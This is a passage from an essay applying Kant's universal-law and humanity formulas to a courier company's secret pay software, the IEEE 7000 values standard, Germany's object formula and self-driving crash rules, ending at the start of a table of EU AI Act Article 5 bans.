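If the team finds no contradiction in imagining a world where everyone follows the policy, it has to look for a contradiction in the will. The managers draw salaries too, and in that world their own employer would offer them the least they would accept. They would have fewer means to their ends, though they would be better off than in a world where nobody helped anyone. A manager might say that she is content for everyone to bargain hard. Kleingeld's discussion of competition partly supports her, because players can all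 will that everyone tries to win when they have agreed to play and the rules set limits. Couriers cannot have agreed to play if they do not know that the company is estimating the lowest pay they would accept. If the company told them, perhaps they would count as having agreed, so an open version of the policy might pass.

It isn't enough for the manager to say she wouldn't mind being paid this way. She would be applying the Golden Rule, whose results, as Kleingeld points out, vary with people's preferences. The Formula of Universal Law is supposed to give the same result whoever applies it.

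### How the wording changes the verdict

| Maxim | If everyone followed it and knew about it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Match pay to each courier, to run an efficient service" | Nothing would break down | Passes, but leaves out what the company is doing |
| "Secretly offer the predicted minimum to couriers whose records show nine low offers accepted in a row, to save money" | Few offers would be affected, and no courier could tell whether hers was one | Passes |
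| "Secretly offer each courier the predicted minimum, to save money" | Nobody could keep the method secret | Fails in conception |
| "Openly offer each courier the predicted minimum, to save money" | It would still work on couriers who cannot hold out | Arguable |
| "Use whatever we secretly know about anyone to leave them the least they will accept, to gain as much as we can" | Couriers, restaurants and landlords would do the same to the company, and two sides cannot both succeed | Fails in conception |
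| "Keep some business information private, to make a profit" | Trade would go on much as it does now | Passes, but is too vague to cover the wrong |

A policy can avoid failing the test because its maxim is too narrow or too vague, so broadening the maxim does not shift the verdict steadily in one direction.

### Tailoring a maxim until it passes

The second row of the table illustrates the tailoring problem, in which someone adds details to a maxim until it passes the test. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) presents a software version of the test. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" and accepts that the software cannot deal with it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents another software version, which avoids the problem by leaving circumstances out of maxims.

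Kant assumes that everyone knows the law being tested. This rules out a law that lets only people named John Doe borrow money on false promises, because lenders would know not to believe anyone of that name. But the assumption does not help when a law depends on conditions the other person cannot see, and software makes such conditions easy to produce. For example, a courier who knows the law still does not know how the system has classified her, so she cannot tell whether it applies to her.

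One reply is that very specific maxims are not real maxims. Pomona College's *Discussion of Kant's Cases* (2023) summarises the philosopher Henry Allison, who argues that maxims are general policies and that nobody has one about a particular person on a particular date. But the course notes also mention a student who thinks that people often excuse bad behaviour as "just this once", and Kant himself describes people who make an exception for themselves only this once. Kahn, in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types*, reports that philosophers still debate how general a maxim has to be. The reply also needs adjusting for software, which can follow a separate rule for each courier every evening. The managers chose the aim of paying as little as possible, not those rules, so the team should test that aim.

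Another reply draws on Korsgaard's example of a mother who resolves to kill her baby if it weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard says this is not a properly formulated maxim, because the baby's weight is not recognisable as a reason for killing it. Similarly, a courier's acceptance of nine low offers is not in itself a reason to pay them less. The company cares about it because it suggests the courier won't notice. The company's actual maxim is therefore "underpay couriers who won't notice", and if every firm were known to follow it, couriers would check every offer.

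A team can check whether a condition is padding by asking whether it would drop the policy if the condition were absent and the savings were the same. If it would keep the policy, the condition should come out of the maxim. This takes judgement, as Sanwoolu (2025) accepts while recommending the formula for aligning AI systems. A team that wants its policy to pass is not well placed to make that judgement alone.

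### Harmless policies that fail and wrongs that pass

Some morally acceptable policies fail the test. For example, a policy of playing tennis at ten on Sundays because the courts are empty then fails because the courts would be full if everyone followed it. Allison replies that this policy is too specific to be a maxim. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) instead recommends rewording such maxims, for example by adding a condition, and argues that this does not let wrongful maxims pass.

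Suppose the courier company sends its riders down a quiet street to avoid traffic. The street would be jammed if every firm did this, but the company's real policy is to use whichever street is quietest. Every firm could follow that policy, because riders can switch streets and still avoid the traffic. Adding "as long as couriers don't know" to the secret pay policy does not fix it in the same way. In a world where everyone knew about the policy, that condition would never be met, and the company would save nothing.

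Wrong acts that pass the test are a more serious problem. Promising depends on a social practice that would collapse if everyone abused it, but killing depends on no such practice. On the logical reading, a world where parents kill babies who cry at night therefore contains no contradiction. Some philosophers argue that the killing involves a contradiction in the will instead. Korsgaard objects that contradictions of that kind usually produce duties that leave people some choice in how to fulfil them, while the duty not to kill a child leaves no such choice.

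Korsgaard's practical reading deals with some cases, such as murdering a rival to get a job. The murderer wants to keep the job, and could not feel secure in it if everyone did the same. But Korsgaard concedes that someone who kills out of hatred wants only the immediate result, which universal killing would not prevent. Kleingeld adds the case of a surgeon who kills a few people for their organs to save a larger number. If every surgeon did this, more people would live, as the surgeon intends. On Kleingeld's own reading, the maxim fails because the surgeon would have to will that others may kill her, which would defeat all her other ends.

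A firm's ordinary wrongs can also pass this test. Suppose the courier company sends riders out in dangerous storms so that meals arrive on time. If every firm did so, meals would still arrive, so on the practical reading there is no contradiction in conception. Kleingeld's reading does better, since a manager cannot coherently will that others risk her life to deliver a meal on time. But she has to imagine herself as a courier to see this, and the managers may never have cycled in a storm.

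### When one firm's policy is nearly universal

Kant's test is normally a thought experiment, because one person's false promise has little effect on lending. A firm whose app handles 80 per cent of a city's deliveries comes close to carrying out the test, because its policy covers most deliveries there. The same could happen if several smaller firms bought the same pay software.

When a policy applies to nearly every courier, a team can observe some effects that it would otherwise have to imagine, such as whether couriers who compare offers start to refuse more of them. But a policy can still work at that scale without passing the test. It no longer depends on the company being an exception, but it may still depend on couriers not knowing about it.

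A policy can be widely used without being a universal law. Kant says that people who make exceptions for themselves turn a universal principle into one that holds only generally. If the company pays every courier in the city the lowest rate it predicts they will accept, but would object if its landlord used secret predictions to set its rent, it is still making an exception for itself.

Scale also makes it tempting for a team to answer "What if everyone did this?" with a list of harms, such as falling incomes across the city. Those harms matter, but they are not contradictions. John Stuart Mill, the utilitarian philosopher, accused Kant of the same error, saying he only ever shows that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone acting immorally.

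### Comparing the verdict with the Formula of Humanity

On most accounts, the secret offers also violate the Formula of Humanity. A courier who accepts $4 agrees to make the trip, but she does not agree to let the company use her past refusals to estimate the lowest pay she will accept. She lacks the knowledge that genuine consent requires. Korsgaard connects the two formulas by arguing that if an action works only because most people do not act that way, whoever does it is using those people. The company's $4 offer looks like an ordinary rate only because other firms pay ordinary rates.

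The two formulas give different results when the team narrows the maxim. The policy about nine low offers can pass the universal-law test, but it still fails the humanity formula because the courier it singles out does not know what the company is doing to her. If the company publishes its method, the result is debatable under both formulas, and in each case the debate is about need. Couriers with no other work may be unable to wait for better pay, and it is disputed whether their agreement is then genuine.

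Kant's preference between universal law and humanity is not clear. According to Kleingeld, he says in the *Groundwork* that it is better to judge maxims by a general formula about universal law. But according to a translator's note in an edition of the *Groundwork*, in his later *Metaphysics of Morals* he bases only one of the sixteen ethical duties he lists, the duty to help others, on universal law, and the rest on humanity.

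For a project team, the Formula of Humanity is more reliable than the universal-law test because the team can check its answers with the people concerned. For example, it can show couriers how the system sets their pay and ask whether they would still accept the offers. The result of the universal-law test depends on how the team words its policy, and two honest teams could word the policy behind the same software differently and reach opposite conclusions. The most useful part of the test for a team is therefore asking whether the policy would still work if everyone followed it and everyone knew about it.

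The universal-law test catches some failures that don't involve using anyone. For example, the company's app doesn't work with screen readers, perhaps because the company has a policy of ignoring customers who cost more to serve than they bring in. If every business followed this policy, anyone who lost their sight might be unable to order food, book a train or open a bank account. The managers cannot rationally want that, since they could lose their sight too.

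## How the IEEE 7000 standard asks the duty question, and what people answer

When the courier company's managers test their own maxim, they choose its wording, and nobody outside the company takes part. By contrast, a team that follows the engineering standard IEEE 7000 describes its system, asks a broad group which values the system could help or harm, and carries the answers through to the design. One of the three questions the team asks comes from duty ethics.

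The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that publishes technical standards. Volunteers spent five years on IEEE 7000, which the IEEE approved in June 2021. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the following year, and the joint edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Companies can choose whether to use it. The standard covers products of every kind, including AI systems, and provides a procedure for which its users must supply the values. According to the scope that ISO/IEC/IEEE published, it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness or privacy.

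Sarah Spiekermann, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, helped start the project and was vice-chair of the working group. She also co-wrote the two main studies of how people answer the questions, so their evidence is not independent.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, use an example to explain why the standard does not begin with a ready-made list of values. Students in Vienna analysed a system that a fashion shop could use to track older customers' movements indoors. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main concern. Another group had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, and concluded that the system's most important value was helpfulness. The two ways of working can therefore lead to different answers, but the list may not have caused the difference, because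 only one group had met the customers.

### Describing the system and asking for values

The team first describes how the system will work, where people will use it and which outside services it relies on. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, illustrate this with a telemedicine start-up whose patients would talk to a doctor by video. The doctor would refer them to specialists whom other doctors rated highly. The start-up planned to rent its video service and data storage from other companies. If hackers broke into the storage, patients would blame the start-up, so the analysis had to cover those companies too.

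The courier company would have to examine its map service. The suspended courier was late because a bridge had closed, and a team that looked only at the company's own software might never ask how quickly the map shows roadworks.

The team then lists everyone the system could affect, including people who never use it. The start-up's list had 20 entries, among them students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors who did not yet have good ratings. The courier company's list should include the pedestrian a courier knocked down and the blind customers who cannot use the app. The ban on mere use overlooks all of them.

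A specialist called the Value Lead guides the work. This person needs to know some moral philosophy and engineering, but is not "the person in charge of ethics", since everyone on the project shares that responsibility. Spiekermann and Winkler list conditions that they think an organisation must meet, such as commitment from its leaders and enough time for the work. The introduction to the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition presents the same conditions only as things that make the standard easier to apply.

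The project team and representatives of the people affected then answer three questions, which Spiekermann and Winkler word roughly as follows:

- For utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results: which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if it came into wide use?
- For virtue ethics, which is about good character: how would wide use affect the character of the people concerned in the long run?
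- For duty ethics: "what personal maxims or value priorities does the project team see affected" that its members consider important enough to preserve in society?

If the people who will use the system have their own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question from that tradition. A team working in southern Africa might take it from Ubuntu.

People rarely answer in philosophical terms. One person who assessed the telemedicine service wondered whether patients would lie to a doctor on video to get a quick sick note, and whether the service encouraged such a lack of accountability. The specialist analysing the answers recorded this as two values, accountability and honesty. The start-up collected 467 such effects on values, 253 positive and 214 negative, and the specialist spent several days grouping them into 14 "core values", including equality and privacy.

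The team also checks each core value against the law and the philosophical literature, because people tend to mention only part of what a value involves. For example, someone worried about a voice assistant may say that nobody should sell her recordings but not think to ask for a way to delete them.

### Ranking the values and turning them into requirements

The company's leaders and the representatives next rank the core values by importance, using seven criteria that Spiekermann and Winkler quote from the standard. The participants consider whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking in light of their own maxims. The other criteria concern the organisation's stated principles, its business mission, the environment and existing ethical guidelines. In the fashion shop, the customers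 might rank helpfulness above privacy, but comparing the ranking with the law would move privacy up again.

The telemedicine start-up's chief executive chose to prioritise equality between patients over doctors' knowledge. One way to build that into the product was to hide patients' insurance status from doctors, so that uninsured patients would not get worse care.

The team then turns each value into "ethical value requirements", which are specific enough to test. For informed consent, for example, the team has to specify that users can find the information at once and that a layperson can understand it. Some requirements have nothing to do with software, such as employing enough shop assistants to respond when customers press a button to summon one.

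Next, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement, and designs a safeguard, or "control", against each threat. For riskier systems it also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains. All of this goes into a Value Register, where numbers link every safeguard to the value it protects. The courier company's entry on suspensions might look like this:

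| Entry in the register | Example |
|---|---|
| Core value | Fairness to couriers |
| What the value involves here | Couriers can explain themselves before they lose work |
| Ethical value requirement | A trained reviewer hears the courier's side before any suspension takes effect |
| Threat | The reviewer has 40 seconds for each case and approves whatever the system suggests |
| Control | The reviewer cannot confirm a suspension until she has opened the route and the courier's reply |

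The company would also have to employ enough reviewers. After launch, the team checks whether couriers get a hearing, and adds new requirements if they do not. The register gives the company a record of why it made each decision, including any decision not to protect something. Inspectors and staff who join later could consult it.

### Personal maxims and the project's maxim

The duty question uses the word "maxim" differently from Kant, for whom a person's maxim can be a bad one. Spiekermann and Winkler define personal maxims as principles that people think they should follow because they believe in a duty towards a good society. Participants therefore name principles they already approve of and consider how the system would affect those principles, but nobody has to write down what the company is doing and why.

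Kant's universal-law procedure would require the courier company's managers to state their policy of secretly offering each courier the least she is likely to accept. The standard's question doesn't require this. An engineer might answer that people should be honest, a courier that equal work deserves equal pay, and a manager that ordinary families should be able to afford a delivered meal. These would all be good answers, and the company would record honesty, equality and affordability as values without anyone having judged the policy. If the people who know how the pay system works don't mention the policy, the others may never find out about it.

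The process also has no step at which a maxim can fail. Participants choose what they wish to preserve, and their wishes differ, whereas Kant's formula is supposed to give everyone the same result.

The 2020 version of the question sounded more Kantian. It asked participants to pick the values so important that they would want their protection to be "recognized as a universal law". The 2022 article drops this phrase but keeps "personal maxims". The working group had also worried about that term, which Spiekermann (2021), in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, gives as an example of philosophical language that engineers might not understand.

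The change probably makes little practical difference, because even the earlier version tested values rather than policies against the idea of a universal law. Almost any value passes, since everyone can consistently want privacy or freedom protected everywhere. A list of values does not show that the secret pay policy depends on couriers not knowing about it.

The working group behind the standard could reply that it never meant the question to decide whether a project is permissible. *Material Value Ethics in a Model Process for Values-Based Design* (Barford, 2021), written by a member of the group, explains that the three theories are only points of view that help people notice values. Understood this way, the question has an advantage over Kant's procedure, because couriers answer it themselves. A courier who says that nobody should lose her income without a hearing may raise something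 the managers would not have thought of. But a company could easily misunderstand a question labelled "duty ethics" and believe that answering it shows the company does its duty.

### The ban on mere use as one criterion among seven

None of the three questions is about whether the project uses anyone merely as a means. Kant's ban comes up only when the company ranks its values, and the second criterion for that ranking is "The organization does not use people merely as a means to some end."

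The ban is an odd criterion for ranking values, because it rules out certain actions however the values are ranked. The courier company could put fairness at the top of its list and still make secret offers, and nothing in the list of criteria gives the ban more weight than the other six.

The criterion also does not define mere use. As an example, Spiekermann and Winkler wrote in 2020 that a company uses its customers only as a means if it creates a service mainly to make money by selling their personal data. They said it should instead give priority to a "higher" value such as the customers' joy or knowledge. The verdict then depends on which purpose the company puts first. This test is closer to Parfit's idea of regarding someone as a mere tool than to any of the accounts based on consent.

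Suppose a company makes an online game to delight its players and secretly sells their data to cover its costs. It would seem to pass because it puts joy first, although the players never agreed to the sale. Another company, purely for profit, buys data from adults who know exactly how it will be used and consider the price fair. That company would seem to fail, although its dealings are much like those between Kant's homeowner and the mason.

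To use the criterion in Kant's sense, a company would have to raise it earlier, while describing the system. For each group on its list, it could ask what it uses these people for, whether they know and have agreed, and whether it would stop if they refused. The standard already has the team make the list, so this would add little work.

### Whether duties come from values

The standard's own theory of values comes from one of Kant's critics, the German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928). Scheler thought that people become aware of values through feeling, as attraction or repulsion. For example, someone may feel repelled when a friend becomes hateful on social media. But in his theory, values do not depend on anyone's feelings or opinions. Spiekermann and Winkler write that privacy remains a value even if a chief executive believes it is outdated. Some values are higher than others, for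 instance because they last longer or go deeper, and acting ethically means choosing the higher ones.

For Scheler, duties derive from values. Suppose an engineer believes she must tell couriers how the company sets their pay. A Kantian might say that she has this duty because couriers cannot agree to a method they don't know about. Scheler would say that honesty is valuable, that she feels its value, and that her sense of duty comes from this feeling.

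Barford develops this into an objection to Kant. If duty comes first, other values matter only as ways of doing one's duty or as harms to avoid, and a designer who thinks like this will overlook much that is worth creating. Barford still wants the standard to include the duty question, because people feel these other values whatever theory they hold and will name them when asked about their duties. Kant's mistake does no damage at this stage, because the team is only collecting values and ranks them later.

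The objection is not entirely fair to Kant, who requires people to make others' happiness one of their own ends, not just a way of doing their duty. But his ban on using people merely as a means does tell a designer very little about what to build.

A Kantian can object that a ranking of values gives people too little protection. If dignity is a status and not a value, as Bader argues, a courier's claim not to be deceived doesn't belong on a list where something else might rank above it. Spiekermann and Winkler reject trading one value off against another, because a higher value comes before a lower one. But a company still has to find out which is higher, and people's feelings about this differ. In the fashion shop, older customers cared less about privacy once they got help in return, and the method relies on the law to correct them. Its designers therefore seem to accept that what people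 feel to be valuable sometimes needs a limit from outside, and Kantians would say that duties exist to set such limits.

Spiekermann and Winkler also object that duty ethics ignores context. They imagine a household robot that must always tell the truth and so reveals to the police of an oppressive regime that a dissident is hiding in the house. This is a version of Korsgaard's murderer at the door. The example counts against a rule without exceptions, but not against Kantian tests in general, because a maxim includes the circumstances in which a person acts.

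### What 71 students answered

Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, tried out the three questions on 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve assessed an app for food couriers, 24 a smart teddy bear for young children, and 35, working in pairs, a telemedicine platform. The platform was a real start-up's product, and the researchers invented the other two. After introductory lessons on the three theories, the students all answered the utilitarian question first, then the virtue question, then the duty question.

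Participants described 1,471 possible effects of the products. Two researchers sorted these and found that 1,264 concerned a value or a virtue, while the rest concerned emotions or personal abilities. The researchers also separated intrinsic values, such as health, which are good for their own sake, from instrumental values, such as ease of use, which are good for what they lead to.

| | Utilitarian question | Virtue question | Duty question |
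|---|---|---|---|
| Value ideas | 583 | 386 | 295 |
| Different values and virtues among them | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| Share of ideas naming an intrinsic value | 46.7% | 21.0% | 56.9% |
| Most common answer for the courier app | Health | Responsibility and reliability | Privacy |

The duty question had the highest share of intrinsic values, and Bednar and Spiekermann take this as a sign that it directs people towards universal principles. But the utilitarian question produced many more ideas overall, and about 272 of them named an intrinsic value, compared with about 168 for the duty question. A team that wants as many such ideas as possible would therefore do better with the utilitarian question. The duty question is more useful for keeping down the proportion of other ideas.

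More than half of the participants answered the duty question with "privacy" for every product. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that some were repeating what the press talks about. They refer to Hannah Arendt's account of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who claimed to have acted on Kantian principles, and warn that companies might similarly mistake profit or growth for a duty because everyone around them pursues it. Something similar but milder happened in the study when more than a fifth gave efficiency as a personal maxim for the telemedicine platform. It is hard to see efficiency as a moral principle, though it may well be worth having.

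The duty question produced some answers that the other questions seldom did, such as freedom and equality. For the telemedicine platform, about a fifth of respondents named dignity.

Twelve students answered the duty question about an imaginary courier app, and only four values came from at least a fifth of them. Seven students named privacy, and three each named health, freedom, and responsibility or reliability. Fairness reached this level only under the utilitarian question, and transparency did not reach it under any of the three questions. The imaginary app had no secret pay system for the students to find, but their answers suggest that a company with such a system shouldn't count on these questions to reveal it.

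Most of the students' ideas were also about individuals. About half concerned an individual's own well-being or character, and only about a tenth concerned purely social values such as cooperation. Hardly any were about the environment.

### Why the duty question produced the fewest ideas

The students always answered the duty question last, when they may have been tired and had already written down the obvious answers. The researchers chose this order after two small pilot studies. In the first, the duty question came second and still produced the fewest ideas, though these were especially critical of the product. In the second, different people answered different questions, and the duty question again produced the fewest ideas. So the order alone probably does not explain the low total.

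It may explain much of the repetition. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, reanalysed the same students' answers, counting a value only the first time a person or team mentioned it. The utilitarian question yielded an average of 9.33 ideas per person or team, the virtue question 5.94 and the duty question 2.50. Across the 54 people or teams, the duty question produced about 135 new ideas, fewer than half of the original 295.

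Whether this is a weakness depends on the purpose of the question. In the 2020 version, participants had to pick the most important of the values they had already found, so repeating "privacy" was a good answer, much like a vote. Bednar and Spiekermann also hoped that the duty question would identify the values that deserved the most attention. But counting new ideas doesn't measure whether students picked the right old ones, or whether they thought again about privacy or only wrote it down again.

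The few new ideas that came from the duty question were unusual. On average, only about three in ten of the people or teams assessing the same product raised each one, compared with almost half for ideas from the utilitarian question. For the courier app, though, three in ten is about four students.

### Comparing the questions with a product roadmap

The 2023 study also compared the three questions with product roadmaps, which companies already use to plan the features they will add to a product over time, based on new technology, customers' needs and what competitors are doing. Each student or pair first drew up a roadmap for their product. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching about the three theories, they answered the three questions about the same product.

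| Average per person or team | Roadmap | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Value ideas | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.33 | 4.94 |

The right-hand column leaves out anything that a person or team had already put in their roadmap. Even so, the questions produced more than three times as many value ideas as the roadmaps. About 62 per cent of the value ideas in the roadmaps were technical, such as ease of use or security, compared with about 5 per cent of those from the questions.

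The difference in harms is unsurprising, because the utilitarian question asked for benefits and harms, while the roadmap instructions asked for features, technical capabilities and competitors. The study had no group that answered a simple question such as "Who could this hurt, and how?" without any philosophy. Such a group might have done just as well, so the study shows that it helps to ask about values and harms, but not that it helps to ask about them in terms of three ethical theories.

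The order of the tasks was also fixed, with the roadmap before the questions. Having already thought about the product once may have given the students more ideas when they answered the questions, but the questions were at a disadvantage because values already in the roadmap no longer counted. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that without a random order, readers should interpret the statistical comparison cautiously.

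They also accept that using students is a potential weakness. The students had a solid background in computing and business, but earned course credit for the exercise and later took an exam on both methods, so they had reason to fill in every part of the form. Because the teddy bear they assessed was imaginary, they could also criticise it without annoying a manager or delaying a launch, as employees might by raising a problem with their own company's product.

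Finally, coming up with ideas doesn't guarantee that a design will change. The students suggested features to go with their values, but nobody built them or checked whether they would have helped anyone. The study measured the number, variety and rarity of people's ideas, and a company could score highly on all three and still rank every uncomfortable idea last.

### Use by companies

There is little evidence of what happens when companies use the standard. In *How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025), a guest author and her interviewees look back on the standard's origins and early adoption in business. The fullest account of a single commercial project comes from msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy that used the standard on a system for Austria's largest private education provider. The system handles the provider's administration and includes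 an AI assistant.

Svenja Schröder, who heads requirements engineering at msg Plaut, describes the project in IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*. The consultancy held workshops before building the system. She says they helped identify risks early and build trust with the client's works council, which represents its employees. The client valued the workshops as a place to speak openly about worries and wishes.

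This is encouraging, particularly the part about the works council, because a group that represents employees can object in a way that a single employee often can't. But Schröder's company sells this kind of work, and the account gives no measurements, no answers to the duty question, and no examples of features that the client changed or dropped as a result.

In one of the earlier trials in which Spiekermann took part, the technology chief of Yoma, a platform run by UNICEF, told her that the method would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. Spiekermann and Winkler also report difficulties. The telemedicine start-up had already settled on its business purpose when the analysis began, and its managers were unwilling to change it much. Companies may also have to give up suppliers that won't let them inspect their systems, and find investors who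 will pay for the extra work.

The start-up's experience suggests that the standard is least useful where a Kantian test would matter most. If the courier company's managers have already decided to make money by paying each courier as little as she will accept, the workshops can improve how the app treats couriers in many other ways, but they can't change that decision unless the managers are willing to reconsider it.

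## Legal limits that no benefit can outweigh

Managers can ignore the results of an IEEE 7000 workshop, but a legal prohibition binds them whether or not they agree with it. If the prohibition is absolute, they also cannot defend a forbidden practice by pointing to the good it does. Kant's ban on using people merely as a means is supposed to work the same way. Few laws are absolute in this sense, and the best-known example comes from German constitutional law.

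### The object formula

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed that degrading a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity violates their dignity, a test that became known as the object formula. The phrase "replaceable quantity" recalls Kant's distinction between price and dignity.

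German courts treat dignity differently from other rights. Parliament may restrict even the right to life if it does so proportionately, so courts weigh the restriction's benefits against its harms. But no purpose can justify violating dignity, so courts instead consider whether the treatment makes someone a mere object.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) applied the formula to hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a small plane in 2003, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. After several frequent flyers complained, the court struck the provision down because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military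 weapons in such an emergency, and because the passengers would be "killed as a means to save others".

The court rejected several arguments for shooting:

- Passengers accept the risk when they board. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- They will die anyway. The court answered that dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live, and that people on the ground could rarely be sure of the facts.
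- They have become part of the weapon. This treats them as things, which is exactly what the formula forbids.
- The state must protect the people on the ground. It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The court held that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because holding them responsible for what they chose to do treats them as people who make choices. It struck down the provision even for these planes, because parliament had no power to authorise the use of military weapons in such an emergency.

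The passengers are less clearly a means in Kant's sense. In the footbridge case, the bystander needs the pedestrian's body to stop the train. The air force does not need the passengers, because shooting down an empty aircraft would protect the people on the ground just as well. Under Kerstein's definition, the state does not use them, since they are only in the way. The court's stronger point is that the state would decide alone whether they live, as if they had no claim. The object formula is therefore broader than the ban on mere use.

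Article 1 of the Basic Law binds the state, not private companies. But according to the Federal Constitutional Court, it also obliges the state to protect people from third parties, and parliament can do that by setting limits for companies.

### Choosing who dies in a crash

The designers of a self-driving car face a similar problem when the car cannot stop in time. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts, led by a former constitutional court judge, to write guidelines. This group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), produced 20 rules. Luetge (2017), a member of the commission, writes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that few if any countries had drawn up a broad ethics code before regulating such cars.

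Under these rules, a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable accident, the software may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It may not offset victims against one another, and people who help create a traffic risk may not sacrifice those who do not. However, under the same rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."

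The commission cites the 2006 judgment and argues that programming is different from the case decided there, because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If a program lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure", it also served the interests of the person who later dies. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Even so, it regards any killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong and refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

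Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted part of this. It bars a vehicle's accident-avoidance system from weighting human lives by personal features, but does not mention the number of victims.

### Lowering everyone's risk beforehand

Suppose the courier company runs driverless vans in a city of a million people. Each year, ten vans cannot stop in time, each with three people ahead and one person on the pavement. A van kills the three if it stays on course and the one if it swerves.

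If the vans never swerve, 30 people die each year, and if they always hit the fewest people, 10 die. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, hitting the fewest people cuts each person's yearly risk of death from 30 in a million to 10 in a million. Before any crash, everyone has reason to prefer vans that hit the fewest people.

But people's habits differ. Suppose 800,000 residents always walk in groups and 200,000, many of them elderly, always walk alone. The company could also make its vans drive more slowly, which would prevent half the crashes.

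| How the vans behave | Deaths per year | Yearly risk for people in groups | Yearly risk for people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | 30 | 37.5 in a million | 0 |
| Hit the fewest people | 10 | 0 | 50 in a million |
| Never swerve, but drive more slowly | 15 | 18.75 in a million | 0 |

The vans that hit the fewest people do so by moving risk onto people who walk alone. They save the most lives but fail the commission's condition that everyone's risk be lowered equally. Driving slowly fails it too, because people who walk alone gain nothing, and few safety measures could meet it literally. But the commission's reasoning about people's interests only requires that nobody's risk goes up, and driving slowly meets that weaker condition.

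It is harder to say whether a van may swerve when everyone's risk really is equal. Here the commission's argument conflicts with the judgment it cites. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane either, and people who fly also spend most of their time on the ground. If hijacked passengers would die anyway, the power to shoot down their plane lowered almost everyone's risk. The Federal Constitutional Court still held that parliament may not authorise such killings in advance. Programming a van to swerve into whichever side has fewer people also authorises killing in advance.

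The commission's comparisons do not remove the difficulty. A vaccine puts at risk the same person it protects, and nobody directs the harm at anyone. The commission says that a manufacturer who took reasonable care is not liable for a death its system causes, just as with an airbag that inflates improperly. But that airbag has malfunctioned, whereas the van that swerves into a pedestrian has done what its designers intended.

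The allowance is consistent if it covers measures that make crashes rarer or less severe, such as lower speeds, better brakes and more distance from pedestrians, but not steering towards someone who was safe. The commission seems to have wanted it to cover more than such measures, because its list of possible programming includes the "lowest possible number of persons injured or killed".

### Critics who think numbers must count

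In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued that the number of people saved does not matter. If one person needs a whole supply of a drug to survive and five others each need a fifth of it, he would toss a coin, because no single person suffers all five deaths. Parfit replied that numbers count because each person counts equally. T. M. Scanlon later gave a version of this argument that does not add up people's losses. If one stranger in danger balances another, a rescuer who ignores a third stranger on one side acts as though that third person made no difference.

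Scanlon's argument is about people who are all already in danger. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving comes close to accepting it in such cases, finding it reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people, but its members could not agree and recommended further study. If a skidding van will hit either three people or one, steering towards the one does not endanger anyone who was safe before, so a Kantian can probably accept it.

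Critics can still object that the difference between the pavement and the road should not matter so much. In the example, a rule against swerving leads to 20 more deaths a year, and driving slowly prevents only 15 of them. Critics can also argue that society already accepts some deaths for the sake of convenience, since vans limited to walking pace would kill almost nobody. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe leaves the democratic legislator to balance the number of accident victims against an efficient flow of traffic.

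The objection is serious, but it does not defeat the rule. Setting a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour means accepting that some people will die, but it does not select who, whereas swerving selects a victim. Kantians do not have to say that life has infinite weight. They claim only that some ways of saving lives are forbidden, and the example shows that people can die as a result.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

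The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a list of flat prohibitions for AI systems. Five years earlier, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In the passage on dignity, the group wrote that people should be treated as moral subjects, rather than "merely as objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated." This wording is close to the object formula.

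Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes them as violating fundamental rights by their inherent nature. The current text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes these four:

| Banned practice | What makes it illegal | Must it cause or be likely to cause significant harm? |
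|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques impair people's ability to decide, so that they do what they otherwise would not have done | Yes |
| Exploiting vulnerability | The system distorts people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation | Yes |
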